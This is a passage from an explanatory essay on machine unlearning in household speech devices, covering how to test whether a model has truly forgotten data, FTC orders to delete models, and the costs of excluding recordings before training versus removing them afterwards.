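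Some systems called unlearning don't remove anything from the model. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that omits a chosen person's words from new transcripts. This could be useful at dinner, but the system has to enrol the person's voice first, and it doesn't undo past training. *Position* (2026) argues for reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. A maker should have to meet that definition before telling customers that its model has "forgotten" them.

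### Checking whether a model has forgotten

A model can stop revealing information and still contain it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) calls this an "illusion of forgetting" and finds it in existing unlearning methods for language models. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing how the model's words are chosen recovered private information that ordinary questions no longer revealed. In one setup, further unlearning made the normal answers look safer but the hidden information easier to recover.

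*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes three ways to check whether a model retains information it was supposed to forget. A tester can train the model on related material, or compress it by storing its parameters less precisely, and see whether the forgotten facts return. The tester can also examine the model's internal calculations for traces of them.

The compression test is especially important for household devices, because makers often compress models to fit on cheap chips. Small changes made during unlearning can disappear when compression rounds the model's parameters. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces an unlearning method whose effects mostly survived compression on a collection of books, but on news articles the score for word-for-word memorisation rose from 1.1 to 5.8. A maker should test the compressed model that it installs in homes.

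A model may also relearn what it was made to forget, since makers keep training their models on new recordings. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that after several common unlearning methods, further training on the forgotten material quickly restored it. A newer method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining the model without that material. If the friend comes to dinner again and mentions the antidepressants, the next update could undo the removal.

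If a model handles several kinds of data, unlearning needs to be tested in each. Wen and colleagues taught a model people's names from photographs, then tried to remove the names using written descriptions. The model largely stopped recognising the descriptions but could still name many of the people in photographs. The researchers didn't test speech, but a maker shouldn't assume that unlearning a transcript also removes what a model learned from the audio.

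### Orders to delete models

Of the settlements that have made companies delete models, the FTC's 2023 settlement with Ring matters most for household devices. The FTC alleged that employees had watched customers' videos and that Ring had used videos to train algorithms without customers' consent. Ring denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete customers' videos and face data from before 2018, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from the videos.

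The Ring order went further than the FTC's settlement over children's Alexa recordings in the same year, which let Amazon keep models it had already trained. A possible explanation is that Ring had no right to train on the videos, while the Alexa case was mainly about keeping data too long. If so, a company that trains on recordings of bystanders without a legal basis risks having to delete the model, while one that only deletes recordings late may be allowed to keep its model.

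Ring wasn't the first company to face such an order. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In December 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, of using face recognition on shoppers without telling them and wrongly flagging some as shoplifters. The shoppers, like the friend at dinner, had no account and had accepted no terms. Rite Aid agreed to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years. In 2024 the FTC also required Avast, a security software company, to delete algorithms derived from people's browsing histories.

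These orders came from settlements, so they bind only the companies involved, and no court decided how far deletion must extend. Companies often use one model to label data for the next, and it isn't clear whether a model trained on those labels must also be deleted. By 2023, Ring had probably replaced many of the models it built before 2018, so it may have lost little by deleting them. Ring's payments went to customers, not to the visitors and delivery workers in their videos.

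The threat of a deletion order is still useful because a maker can't know in advance how much the order will cover. If the maker trains its main speech model on recordings it may not have the right to use, it could have to delete or retrain that model. Using those recordings only to train a separate, smaller model limits the loss.

### The cost of excluding recordings and of removing them later

| | Excluding before training | Removing after training |
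|---|---|---|
| **What the maker has to find** | Speech from anyone who hasn't agreed | One person's recordings, all copies, and every model that used them |
| **Main expense** | Lost speech from owners, and paid volunteers to replace it | Retraining or unlearning, testing, and updating devices |
| **What the bystander has to do** | Nothing | Learn about the recording and ask |
| **What happens after a mistake** | Some bystanders' speech reaches training | The model may still reveal the person, or may stop understanding them |

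Excluding people's speech before training can also discard useful data. In one of the tests of speaker filters, a strict setting discarded more than half of the owner's speech. But the maker loses that data only once and can replace it. Removing speech from a trained model takes work for every request and every affected model, and the result is harder to check.

Suppose a maker has ten million smart speakers in use and, to pick an invented rate, one in 10,000 prompts a removal request each month. That would produce 1,000 requests a month, or about 33 a day. No maker could retrain a large model 33 times a day. The maker could instead collect the requests, leave those recordings out of the next scheduled training run, and retire the old model by a fixed date. Until then, the speakers would still run a model trained on recordings of people who had asked for removal.

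A waiting period would make many of these removals unnecessary. If the maker held recordings for 30 days before training on them, the partner could review the week's requests, and the owner could remove Saturday's dinner after talking to the friend. Deleting a recording during those 30 days would take almost no work, because no model would have learned from it yet. The maker would have to train on slightly older data and keep some recordings longer than it otherwise might. A waiting period wouldn't help a friend who never finds out about the recording, so it can't replace exclusion.
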